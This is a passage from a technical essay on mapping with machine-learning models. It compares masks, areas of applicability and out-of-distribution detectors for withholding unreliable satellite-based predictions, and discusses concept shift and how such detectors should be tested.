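| Failure rate with every image kept | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Risk at 75% retained, SHRUG-FM | 0.223 | 0.149 | 0.471 |
| Risk at 75% retained, best single signal | 0.203 | 0.139 | 0.471 |
| Risk at 50% retained, SHRUG-FM | 0.090 | 0.107 | 0.425 |
| Risk at 50% retained, best single signal | 0.137 | 0.108 | 0.412 |
| Area under risk curve, SHRUG-FM | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.392 |
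| Area under risk curve, best single signal | 0.224 | 0.159 | 0.451 |

Withholding clearly works for burn scars and floods. It helps much less with landslides, where more than 40% of the retained maps still fail after half are withheld. At these failure rates, a perfect ranking would give areas of about 0.06 for burn scars, 0.02 for floods and 0.18 for landslides. SHRUG-FM therefore achieves roughly 63%, 51% and 39% of the possible improvement over withholding images at random.

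The claim by Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues that SHRUG-FM's combined rule "consistently outperforms all single-signal baselines" holds for the area under the curve, but not at the retained shares a mapmaker is likely to use. With 75% of images retained, a single signal does as well or better on every task. With 50% retained, SHRUG-FM has a clear lead only for burn scars, and its result there varied by about 0.04 between training runs. For landslides, the difference at 50% is less than one of the 34 retained images.

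For floods, mutual information alone matches SHRUG-FM at 50% and beats it at 75%, but its area is much worse. Most of that difference must come from cut-offs that keep less than half of the images, which means that some of the images with the lowest uncertainty are failures, as in the ten-tile example. The way the score is averaged may contribute, because an ensemble that misses a flood almost completely has few or no flooded pixels over which to average its uncertainty, so its score may be low.

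The next table gives the area under the risk curve when the tree may use only some of the signals. Lower is better.

| Signals available to the tree | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.160 | 0.114 | 0.392 |
| All except place | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.381 |
| Uncertainty only | 0.138 | 0.104 | 0.412 |
| Embedding distances only | 0.198 | 0.210 | 0.494 |
| Place only | 0.351 | 0.205 | 0.604 |

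The full set of signals never performs best. Uncertainty alone does better for burn scars and floods, and the place signals alone do worse than random for burn scars and landslides. Embedding distances seem to help with landslides, though those results vary a lot between runs.

Over 30 runs, every selected tree used mutual information. The density of pretraining locations appeared in every flood tree and about half of the burn-scar trees. The only other place feature to appear was river area, in one landslide run. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues keep the place features because these features help people interpret the output, but a feature that the tree doesn't use can't explain why it withheld an image.

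Much of SHRUG-FM's advantage over single signals may come from training on failures rather than from combining different kinds of signal. For burn scars, a tree trained on labelled failures with only the two uncertainty measures (the "uncertainty only" row) has an area of 0.138, compared with 0.240 for ranking images directly by mutual information, which involves no such training.

### How new were the test places?

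The burn-scar images all come from the contiguous United States. *PANGAEA* (2024), a benchmark that includes the same dataset, describes a random split of 804 images, with two-thirds for training and one-third for validation. SHRUG-FM's split has nearly the same proportions, with 539 images for fitting and tuning and 263 for testing. If it is the same split, the test images show new fires in regions that the training data already covers.

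The flood test is stricter. In *Global flood extent segmentation in optical satellite images*, Portalés-Julià, Mateo-García and colleagues (2023) chose test maps from a wide range of locations and biomes and kept their flood events out of the training data. But the training floods also come from around the world, so the test covers new events but does not hold out an entire region. The 1,936 test images are slices of larger scenes, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

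The landslide images come from an inventory in *Landslide mapping with deep learning* (Orynbaikyzy, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025). The inventory covers 28 events around the world, most of them single landslides. SHRUG-FM cuts this imagery into 334 small images. Splitting them by event rather than by image would prevent pieces of one landslide from appearing in both the training and test data.

None of these experiments fits the tree on some continents and applies it to another. They show that a selection rule can find failures among images broadly like those used to fit it. The relation between the signals and failure may change in a new region. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is sensitive to such changes and recommend refitting it periodically with new labels, which isn't possible in a region without labels.

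The SHRUG-FM paper also proposes using the rule for triage, with accepted maps going straight into automated systems and withheld ones going to an analyst or a more accurate model. This seems to fit the results better than deleting the withheld maps. When SHRUG-FM keeps the maps for half of the burn-scar images, about 12 of the 131 retained maps fail, but about 57 of the 132 withheld maps are good enough to use.

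### Old-growth forest in the Carpathians

Published maps use simpler rules. In September 2026, *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* combined an area of applicability (AOA) with a forest mask to work out where a Romanian model might apply. The model predicts the probability of old-growth forest from terrain, distance to roads and paths, and Tessera embeddings. Its training labels come from the Făgăraș Mountains, an area of about 212,000 hectares.

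The forest mask is applied first and keeps only 100-metre cells with at least 50% tree cover. It uses WorldCover, a global land-cover map from the European Space Agency. Unlike CORINE, the more established European map, WorldCover includes Ukraine, which contains part of the range. The remaining forest is then divided into cells inside and outside the AOA.

| Forest | Share inside the AOA |
|---|---|
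| Făgăraș study area | 98.4% |
| Whole Carpathian range | 65.0% |
| Range, 700–2,000 m | at least 78% |
| Range, below 400 m | 18.3% |
| Range, above 2,000 m | 32.0% |

Of the range's 9.90 million hectares of forest, 6.44 million are inside the area of applicability (AOA) and about 3.46 million are outside. Most of the lowland forest is outside, which is reasonable because the model was trained on data from mountains. Masking everything outside the study area would have discarded all of the roughly 6 million hectares of similar forest elsewhere in the range.

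The researchers did not test the model's accuracy outside the study area. They published predictions only for the Făgăraș Mountains, so no old-growth map of the whole range accompanies the mask.

The study's main accuracy score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises when the model finds more old-growth parcels with fewer false alarms. The score was 0.84 when training parcels could lie close to the test parcels and 0.73 when a 10 km gap separated them. A model with no skill would score 0.21. For mapping the range, 0.73 is the more relevant figure because most of the range is much more than 10 km from the Făgăraș labels, and even that may be optimistic.

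### Why the nematode map left out Antarctica

Van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues handled unfamiliar land very differently in the global nematode map mentioned earlier, which they described in *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (2019). They compiled 6,759 soil samples and trained a random forest on 73 predictors. The samples covered 1,915 map pixels of about 1 km², including 39 in Antarctica.

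They left out those 39 because several predictor layers had limited coverage there. The map therefore had no predictions for Antarctica, even though it had been sampled, but it did have predictions for central Africa and northeast Asia, where there were no samples. A gap on a map may have nothing to do with the model's reliability, and a reader can't tell unless the legend gives the reason.

The researchers checked for extrapolation. On 84% of the world's land pixels, at least 90% of the predictors were within the range of the samples. For a stricter test, they compressed the predictors into 11 combined variables, drew a convex hull around the samples for each of the 55 possible pairs of variables, and counted how many hulls contained each pixel. Only 62% of pixels were inside all 55.

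A hard mask based on the second test would have removed 38% of the land. Van den Hoogen and colleagues instead published the results as graded maps alongside complete predictions. They noted that the Sahara and the Arabian Desert had the most extrapolation, but the main map still shows predictions there.

The paper predicted values everywhere partly because its headline figure, a global total of 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes, requires a value for every pixel with soil. The researchers used a land-cover map to exclude permanent snow, ice and open water from the sum. Deserts probably have little effect on the total, since the median desert sample had 81 nematodes per 100 g of soil, compared with 2,329 in tundra. Northeast Asia could have a much larger effect, because boreal forest and tundra account for 38.7% of the estimated total and the region contains a great deal of both.

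### Blank, shade or exclude by land cover?

The main advantage of a hard mask is that later users can't easily ignore it. *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables and the challenge of assessing them* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2022) describes how errors pass from one map to another. A widely used global soil map took modelled climate maps as predictors, and the nematode map then took the soil map as one of its predictors. Each step used the previous predictions as if they were measurements. If the earlier maps had marked the areas where their quality couldn't be assessed, the later maps could have left those areas out.

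Graded reliability layers preserve more information than a mask with a fixed cutoff, and they let users choose their own limits. In the Carpathians, the threshold for the area of applicability (AOA) is a dissimilarity index of 0.443, but predictions for forest at 0.45 are hardly less reliable than those at 0.44. However, a graded layer helps only users who open it, and many will download the prediction file alone.

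The layer also has to identify places that the training data doesn't cover. *Expanding agroforestry can increase nitrate retention and mitigate the global impact*, which maps nitrogen processes in soil, uses the spread among the predictions of a random forest's trees instead of an AOA. Its maps show high spread in deserts, polar regions and other places without observations, but the earlier rainfall example showed why a mapmaker can't count on spread being high in such places.

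Land-cover masks are the simplest option. They remove places where a prediction would be meaningless, such as old-growth forest on a lake, but they can't distinguish forest that resembles the training data from forest that doesn't. All 3.46 million hectares outside the Carpathian AOA passed the forest mask. Land-cover maps also contain errors, so any forest that WorldCover misses is also missing from the old-growth map, even if the model's prediction there would have been accurate.

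These masks work best together. A land-cover mask can limit the map to the relevant land cover, a hard limit can remove predictions that the training data don't support, and a graded layer can rank the rest by reliability. The legend should give each kind of gap its own colour, because map users need to respond differently to "no forest here" and "no reliable prediction here".

### What a blank area costs

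Meyer and Pebesma point out that the reference data behind global ecological maps are concentrated in Europe and North America, and clustered around heavily researched sites even there. A mask based on such data will often remove predictions where people have few other sources of information and keep them where good local maps already exist.

Blank pixels also complicate totals. Suppose a mask keeps 600,000 hectares of a country's farmland, 200,000 of them under maize, and withholds another 400,000. The country's maize area could be anywhere from 200,000 to 600,000 hectares. Software that treats missing pixels as zero would report 200,000. Applying the retained land's one-third maize share to the withheld land would give a total of about 333,000 hectares, but this assumes that the two areas are alike, when the mask separates them because they differ.

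Meyer and Pebesma nevertheless argue that distributing global maps without reliable error estimates or the limits of applicability is "not congruent with basic scientific integrity". They are right that a complete map suggests knowledge that nobody has. But people still have to make decisions about the areas left blank. A district officer who has to allocate seed next month may fall back on an older map or a guess, and either could be worse than the withheld prediction, since error outside an AOA is unknown and not necessarily high.

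The case for a hard mask is strongest when the predictions feed directly into totals or other models, where nobody will look at individual pixels. Someone who can check a few fields will get more use from a separate, clearly marked layer containing the withheld predictions.

Mapmakers can sometimes reduce the area they have to withhold without collecting new data. In *Global maps from local data*, Ludwig, Moreno Martínez and colleagues (2022) recreated the nematode map and maps of potential tree cover and specific leaf area, and calculated their AOAs. When they kept only the predictors that helped the models predict places without training samples, the AOAs grew without a significant loss of prediction quality in well-sampled areas. Each predictor is another way for a pixel to differ from the training data, so removing the unhelpful ones brings more land inside the AOA.

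Dropping a predictor carries the same risk as giving it a low importance weight, because it may still matter outside the sampled sites. *Assessing and improving the transferability of current global spatial prediction models* (Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues, 2023) concluded that, even with fewer predictors, reliable global maps without gaps were not possible with the available data.

### Using the gaps to plan fieldwork

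A mask also shows where new labels would extend the map. The nitrogen study uses its areas of high uncertainty to suggest sites for future measurements. In a conference abstract on *SHRUG-FM*, Cohrs, Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues (2026) report that model failures cluster in particular regions and in particular water and climate conditions, which could guide the choice of pretraining images.

In the Carpathian study, researchers narrow the search for new field sites by finding each forest pixel's nearest training pixel in predictor space. For 1.02 million hectares of forest across the range, that training pixel is old-growth. About 0.32 million of those hectares are outside the area of applicability (AOA), and the researchers identify them as the places where new labels would contribute most. They make up about 9% of the excluded forest. Sending field teams to the most unfamiliar pixels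 instead would often waste their time, since those may be glaciers or bare rock.

The shortcut could miss old-growth forest of a kind that the Făgăraș Mountains lack. Outside the AOA, even the nearest training pixel is not very similar, so the closest match for an ancient lowland forest might be a young plantation. A few visits to the other 91% would test for this. They would also supply confirmed examples of forest that is not old-growth, which, according to the study, are just as necessary for mapping the rest of Europe.

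If the budget allows only a few new sampling sites, a mapmaker can estimate in advance how many withheld pixels each would bring into the area of applicability (AOA). For each candidate site, the mapmaker counts the withheld pixels that lie within the AOA threshold distance of it in predictor space. The mapmaker picks the site with the highest count, removes the pixels it covers, and recounts for the remaining candidates. A site typical of a large unsampled plain would rank far above one in an unusual mountain valley, even if the valley has the higher dissimilarity index. The team should collect several labels at each chosen site so that the new part of the AOA doesn't depend on a single point.

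## Which errors do these methods miss?

Masks, detectors and uncertainty estimates all compute their scores from a model's inputs, so they can't detect a change that affects only the labels. They also often flag harmless changes.

### Identical images, different labels

Suppose satellite images of two regions contain the same spectral signatures in the same proportions. Of the pixels with a certain green signature, 90% are pasture in the first region but only 10% are in the second, where the rest are fodder crops. A model trained in the first region labels all of these pixels "pasture", so its accuracy on them falls from 90% to 10% in the second region, while its confidence stays the same because its inputs haven't changed.

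A detector that uses only the imagery computes a score S(x) from each pixel's values x. If two regions have the same distribution of x, they also have the same distribution of S(x), so the AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5. This holds whether the score is a dissimilarity index, an ensemble's disagreement or a diffusion model's reconstruction error. These scores also can't identify the misclassified pixels within the second region, because pixels with the same values get the same score whatever their labels.

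More unlabelled images describe a target region's inputs more precisely, but they can't show which labels go with those inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows this for conformal prediction by constructing two possible target regions with the same inputs but different labels. The two regions need different thresholds, but any rule that uses no labels from the target region behaves identically in both.

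*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that complete knowledge of the home region and of the new region's inputs is not enough to estimate an arbitrary model's accuracy in the new region. The estimate also requires an assumption that determines P(Y | X), the probability of each class given the inputs, in the new region. Two plausible assumptions are covariate shift and label shift. Under label shift, the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before.

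Assuming covariate shift can imply that a model's accuracy falls in a new region, while assuming label shift implies that it rises. In a hypothetical home region, half the fields are pasture and half are crops. In August, 90% of the pastures and 30% of the crop fields are green, so 60% of all fields are green. A model that labels green fields as pasture and brown ones as crops is 80% accurate. In the new region, 84% of fields are green. Under covariate shift, green fields are still pasture 75% of the time and brown fields are still crops 87.5% of the time, so accuracy falls to 77%. Under label shift, pastures and crop fields are each green as often as before, so 90% of the fields must be pasture, and accuracy rises to 88%.

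Retraining without local labels has the same problem. Suppose greenness and field size both separate pasture from crops in the home region, but only one does in the new region. No amount of labelled data from the home region and unlabelled data from the new region can show which feature to keep, because the two possibilities differ only in the new region's labels. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example with two abstract features.

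### How realistic is this case?

Real regions rarely have identical imagery, so this is a limiting case, but milder versions are probably common. *A Sentinel-2 multi-year, multi-country benchmark dataset for crop classification and segmentation* (2022) describes concept shift as prevalent across regions and notes that regional agricultural policies can give the same crop different spectral signatures. If wheat in the new region looks like barley in the training region, a detector may not flag it, because barley is in the training data.

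Concept shift can't be severe everywhere, though. *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025) found that models could often map crops in another region without local labels if they used suitable spectral and seasonal features. They failed where the source region lacked the range of variation present in the target, and a distance-based mask might catch that failure. But farmers in the study countries rarely grow several crops in one field, so the results don't show how well models would transfer to sub-Saharan Africa and parts of South Asia, where this practice is common.

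### Labels, better predictors and coordinates

A few local labels can expose a severe concept shift. If the model is 90% accurate on pixels with the green signature, a mapmaker who checks ten of them at random has about a 0.2% chance of finding five or fewer correct. If the model is 10% accurate, that result is almost certain. Detecting a smaller drop, from 90% to 80%, takes roughly 70 random labels for an 80% chance of success with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

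A justified assumption about how the regions differ can replace some of these labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* reports that conformal thresholds set separately for each class in the home region stayed close to their target coverage under pure label shift, where only the class proportions change. The Sentinel-2 benchmark paper describes a method that estimates how much earlier or later a crop develops in another region. Both approaches fail if the regions differ in ways they don't account for.

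Another remedy is to add a predictor that explains why the labels differ. Suppose pixels with the green signature are pasture 95% of the time where livestock density is high and 5% of the time where it is low. If 94% of these pixels are in high-density areas in the first region and 6% in the second, pasture makes up about 90% and 10% of them, as before. A model that includes livestock density as a predictor can be 95% accurate in both regions. Adding the predictor turns what was concept shift with imagery alone into covariate shift, and the training region contains a few examples of the low-density pixels that are common in the second region.

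Coordinates also separate the regions but don't explain why they differ. With longitude as a predictor, a detector could reach an AUROC of 1.0 by flagging every pixel in the second region. It would also flag a third region where the signature still indicates pasture 90% of the time. If the training sites have a standard deviation of 2° in longitude, a region 20° away is ten standard deviations from their average. Unless the model gives longitude very little weight, the whole region will probably fall outside the area of applicability, and the mask will simply outline the area where the training data were collected.

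### Changes that the network discards

Sometimes a change is visible in the imagery but not in the network's embeddings, so methods that rely on the embeddings miss it. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis score could detect dogs. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped.

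Li and colleagues tested how much information was missing in larger networks by training a linear classifier on embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar photographs, labeled as such. Even with these labels, which a real detector never has, the classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets, so adjusting a detector's threshold can't recover the missing information.

Keeping only the directions in the embedding that best separated familiar from unfamiliar photographs raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others. Tuning a detector on deserts may therefore make it worse at recognising plantations as unfamiliar.

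### Harmless differences

Detectors also flag images that a model classifies correctly. In *OpenEarthSensing*, Xiang and colleagues trained networks on 94 classes of colour satellite images and tested them on other collections that included drone and infrared images. Detection performance fell by about 30–40% when the type of sensor changed, and the detectors often marked images of known classes as unfamiliar. For example, an airport has very different pixel values in an infrared image, but it still belongs to a known class.

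Almansour and Tonguz report the accuracy figures needed to assess the possible downside of such flags. They trained three networks on aerial scenes from NWPU-RESISC45 and tested them on two separately collected datasets, AID and UC Merced, using only the classes the datasets share.

| Network | Home accuracy, AID classes | Accuracy on AID | Home accuracy, UC Merced classes | Accuracy on UC Merced |
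|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 88.2% | 98.2% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% | 91.0% | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

The shift reduced every network's accuracy. But a perfect OOD detector would flag every image from UC Merced or AID, so it would discard more correct predictions when the model is more robust. On UC Merced, it would discard more than five correct ResNet-18 predictions for each wrong one. On AID, it would discard 14 correct ViT-B/16 predictions for each wrong one.

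### When most flags are false alarms

A detector could produce many more false alarms than correct flags, even if predictions for unfamiliar land were always worth withholding. Suppose 10% of 10,000 tiles are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 37% of the familiar tiles, as TARDIS did in its eastern Europe test. It would flag 950 unfamiliar tiles and 3,330 familiar ones, so only 22% of its flags would be correct.

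For an OOD share q, a detection rate r and a false alarm rate f, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{rq}{rq+f(1-q)}$$

The same detector can therefore look very different on different maps.

| OOD tiles in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 3,663 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 3,330 | 22% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 1,850 | 72% |

With 1,000 OOD tiles, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 37% to 10.6% for half the flags to be right. The 37% rate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across ten repetitions by Ekim and colleagues, or about 900 false alarms on this map.

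The detector removes nearly all the out-of-distribution tiles, leaving 50 among the 5,720 it keeps. This may justify its drawbacks if a single out-of-distribution tile could cause serious harm. For ordinary mapping, the benefit depends on how often the model is wrong on each kind of land.

Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of familiar tiles and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and that within each group the detector is as likely to flag a correct tile as a wrong one. The whole map then has 1,300 wrong tiles, an error rate of 13%. The detector removes 43% of the map, including 713 wrong tiles and 3,567 correct ones. This lowers the error rate by less than three percentage points, to 10.3%, because most of the wrong tiles were on familiar land.

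### Judging one image or a group

A detector can score each new image separately, or it can test whether a group of new images has the same distribution as a reference sample. Almansour and Tonguz compared the two approaches using three free software packages. They scored single images with PyTorch-OOD and tested groups of 16, 32 or 64 images with Alibi-Detect and NannyML.

The single-image scores were weak. With ResNet-18 and images from UC Merced, six methods had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. The Mahalanobis score was best, and MSP, the network's highest class probability, reached 0.72. FPR95 was between 0.83 and 0.88. If out-of-distribution images are the positive class, catching 95% of the UC Merced images would also flag more than four-fifths of the home images.

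Group tests generally detected the shift more reliably, especially with larger groups. The Cramér–von Mises test in Alibi-Detect, which compares cumulative distributions, had a high detection rate even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, did poorly with small groups and improved with larger ones. The ranking of the tests also varied with the network and the new dataset.

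The comparison somewhat favours group tests. AUROC and FPR95 account for false alarms, but Almansour and Tonguz report only how often the group tests detected a shift in shifted groups, not how often they gave false alarms on groups of home images. A test that always reported a shift would therefore score 100%.

There is still a good statistical reason to expect groups to do better. Suppose single-image scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the new region raises their average by δ. For the average score of n independent images, the AUROC is

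$$\text{AUROC}_n=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A δ of 0.87 gives an AUROC of 0.73 for one image and 0.99 for a group of 16. The random variation between images largely cancels out, but the shift they share doesn't.

This advantage depends on the whole group having shifted. If a tenth of the images come from unfamiliar land, the average rises by only 0.087, and the AUROC for groups of 16 drops to about 0.60. Neighbouring tiles also resemble each other, so 16 tiles from one valley contain less information than 16 independent images.

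With large groups, by contrast, a group test can detect shifts that have no effect on the predictions. Given 10,000 independent tiles, it will almost always detect a shift of just 0.05 standard deviations. A test on an entire country will therefore probably find a difference. That could justify collecting some local labels, but it doesn't identify which fields to withhold.

### Ten detectors on three collections

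An earlier evaluation, which Almansour and Tonguz cite, compared ten deep-learning detectors for classifying overhead scenes. It first withheld some classes from UC Merced, AID and EuroSAT in turn and tested whether the detectors could recognise them. It then tested the detectors on unfamiliar images from other overhead collections, divided into two sets by class. The table gives the AUROC for three of the detectors on UC Merced, AID and EuroSAT, in that order. ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the embedding with the class scores.

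| Detector | Withheld classes, same collection | Other collection, first set | Other collection, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.79 / 0.79 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.92 / 0.89 |
| ViM | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.83 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.96 / 0.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.45 / 0.38 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 0.31 / 0.95 |

The three detectors perform almost equally in the first column, where 30% of the classes were withheld, but differ greatly on images from another collection. The nearest-neighbour detector scored below chance in three of the six tests, which means that images from the other collection were typically closer to the training images than test images from the same collection were. A fault in the implementation could explain this, especially as the same method worked well on EuroSAT. Either way, success at detecting withheld classes didn't predict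 success on images from another collection.

A method can also have a good AUROC but an unusable threshold. In the second set for EuroSAT, MSP had an AUROC of 0.89 but an FPR95 of 100%. Many images may have had a confidence of exactly 1 after rounding, in which case no threshold could separate them.

### Which tests changed the geography?

Tests across datasets are useful for finding weaknesses, but the datasets can differ in resolution, processing, viewing angle and how people chose the images, as well as in region.

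| Test | What changed |
|---|---|
| Ekim and colleagues, western to eastern Europe | Region, with the same satellites |
| Ekim and colleagues, buildings in disaster areas | Place, disaster or date |
| Gawlikowski and colleagues, three groups of cities | Region, within one Sentinel-2 dataset |
| Le Bellier and Audebert, Germany and Louisiana | Region, within one dataset |
| Almansour and Tonguz | Dataset, including its locations and type of imagery |
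| Evaluation of ten detectors | Withheld classes, then the dataset |
| Xiang and colleagues | Dataset, and in some tests the sensor |

Tests within one dataset are the best guide for regional maps. They don't completely isolate the effect of geography, because season, weather and the mix of land cover also vary between regions. But a mapmaker who keeps the same satellite will face those differences too, and won't face a change from satellite to drone images.

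### A distance between whole regions

A mapmaker choosing between models from several countries needs to estimate how well each will transfer to the whole region before deciding which tiles to mask. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) makes this estimate using optimal transport, which measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another.

A nearest-neighbour distance misses changes in proportion that optimal transport detects. Suppose the home region is 80% plains and 20% hills, the new region is 20% plains and 80% hills, and the distance between plains and hills is 1. The transport plan with the least total movement leaves the shared 40% in place and moves 60% of the home region from plains to hills, so the distance between the regions is 0.6. Yet every pixel in the new region may have a close match in the training data, and so a dissimilarity index near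 zero.

Zhang and colleagues define the distance between two images as a mixture of how different they look and how far apart their locations are:

$$d_{ij}=\lambda\,d^{\text{image}}_{ij}+(1-\lambda)\,d^{\text{location}}_{ij}$$

A plan π specifies how much of each home image i to match with each image j from the new region. In its simplest form, the distance between the regions is the cost of the cheapest plan:

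$$D=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,d_{ij}$$

Every home image has the same total weight, as does every image in the new region. The exact calculation is slow for large collections, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it.

The location part can be the distance on the ground or the distance between embeddings of the coordinates. These embeddings come from two pretrained networks. SatCLIP was trained to match coordinates with satellite images, and GeoCLIP to match them with geotagged Flickr photographs. Places on different continents can therefore have similar embeddings even though their longitude and latitude are far apart.

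### How well does it predict transfer loss?

Unlike most of the tests of geographic loss described earlier, this one includes a locally trained model. For source region s and target region t, the relative change in accuracy is

$$\Delta_{s,t}=\frac{A_{s\to t}-A_{t\to t}}{A_{t\to t}}\times100\%$$

where the first letter shows where the model was trained and the second where it was tested. In the earlier example of hillside terraces, where the foreign model was 60% accurate, Δ is −8% if a local model reaches 65% and −29% if it reaches 84%.

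The satellite test used 152,196 images of 62 land-use and building classes in 25 countries. The table shows how closely each version of the distance tracked the loss in accuracy between pairs of countries. The rank correlation measures whether accuracy falls more for pairs farther apart by that distance.

| Distance based on | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance on the ground | 0.24 | 0.09 |
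| Image embeddings | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| SatCLIP location embeddings | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| GeoCLIP location embeddings | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Image and GeoCLIP embeddings, equally weighted | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Distance on the ground is a poor guide, which is further evidence against basing a mask on it. The best version uses only the samples' coordinates and no images from either region. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GeoCLIP's embeddings contain human and environmental patterns that also affect satellite images. If so, the embeddings may supply some of the context that pixel values lack.

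An R² of 0.41 is useful for shortlisting source countries, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Each country also appears in many country pairs, so the pairs provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. Zhang and colleagues tested only countries with plenty of training data, so the results don't cover countries with little data, where predicting transfer loss would be most valuable.

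They also used the distance to choose training countries, though only for Flickr photographs and captions. In the photograph tests, limited to 2,000 training images, they repeatedly added the country that brought the combined training set closest to the target. This beat choosing countries at random when the target was China, Brazil or the United States. However, going from one to five source countries reduced accuracy in the United States.

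The limit in the pasture example also applies to this method. With image embeddings, the distance between those two regions is zero. GeoCLIP embeddings could separate them, but the distance would be the same whether or not the pasture had become fodder crops. The method also gives only one number per region, so it can't identify the bad tiles within a region.

### A test worth passing

A convincing test of a detector would measure whether it ranks a model's actual errors in regions held out from every stage of tuning. It could work as follows:

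1. Before training begins, set aside several whole regions, including some that the model is likely to map well.
2. Train the model, choose the detector's settings and layer, and fix its threshold without using any labels from those regions. If a detector needs unlabelled images of its deployment area, provide them only once the settings are fixed.
3. Collect labels at random locations in each region that was set aside, and mark each prediction as right or wrong.
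4. Within each region, calculate the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones, and draw the risk curve.
5. Apply the threshold from home unchanged, and report the retained share and the error rate among the retained predictions.
6. Compare the results with MSP and with withholding predictions at random.

The fourth step has to treat regions separately, because pooling them can make a useless detector look informative. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on 1,000 home tiles and 80% accurate on 1,000 new ones. A detector that scores every new tile 1 and every home tile 0 has a pooled AUROC of 0.67 for errors. Within either region, its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help decide which part of the new map to keep.

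Test regions need to be held out from detector development as well as model training, because a detector can adapt to the particular shifts used to develop it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the best directions for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image harmed detection of others. Ekim and colleagues derived TARDIS's cluster settings from EuroSAT and xBD, the same datasets they used to report its performance.

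Existing work meets parts of this standard. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues rank actual failures with SHRUG-FM, but they don't test the rule on regions that were left out when fitting it. Meyer and Pebesma compare expected with true errors inside the area of applicability, where the average R² was 0.21, but their maps are simulated.

A real test would need a fair number of labels. If a region has 400 random labels and the model is wrong on 80 of them, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about ±0.07. In that case, 400 labels are enough to show that the detector beats chance, but often too few to choose between two good detectors. Testing both detectors on the same labels makes the comparison more precise, and adding regions shows whether the same one does better in each.
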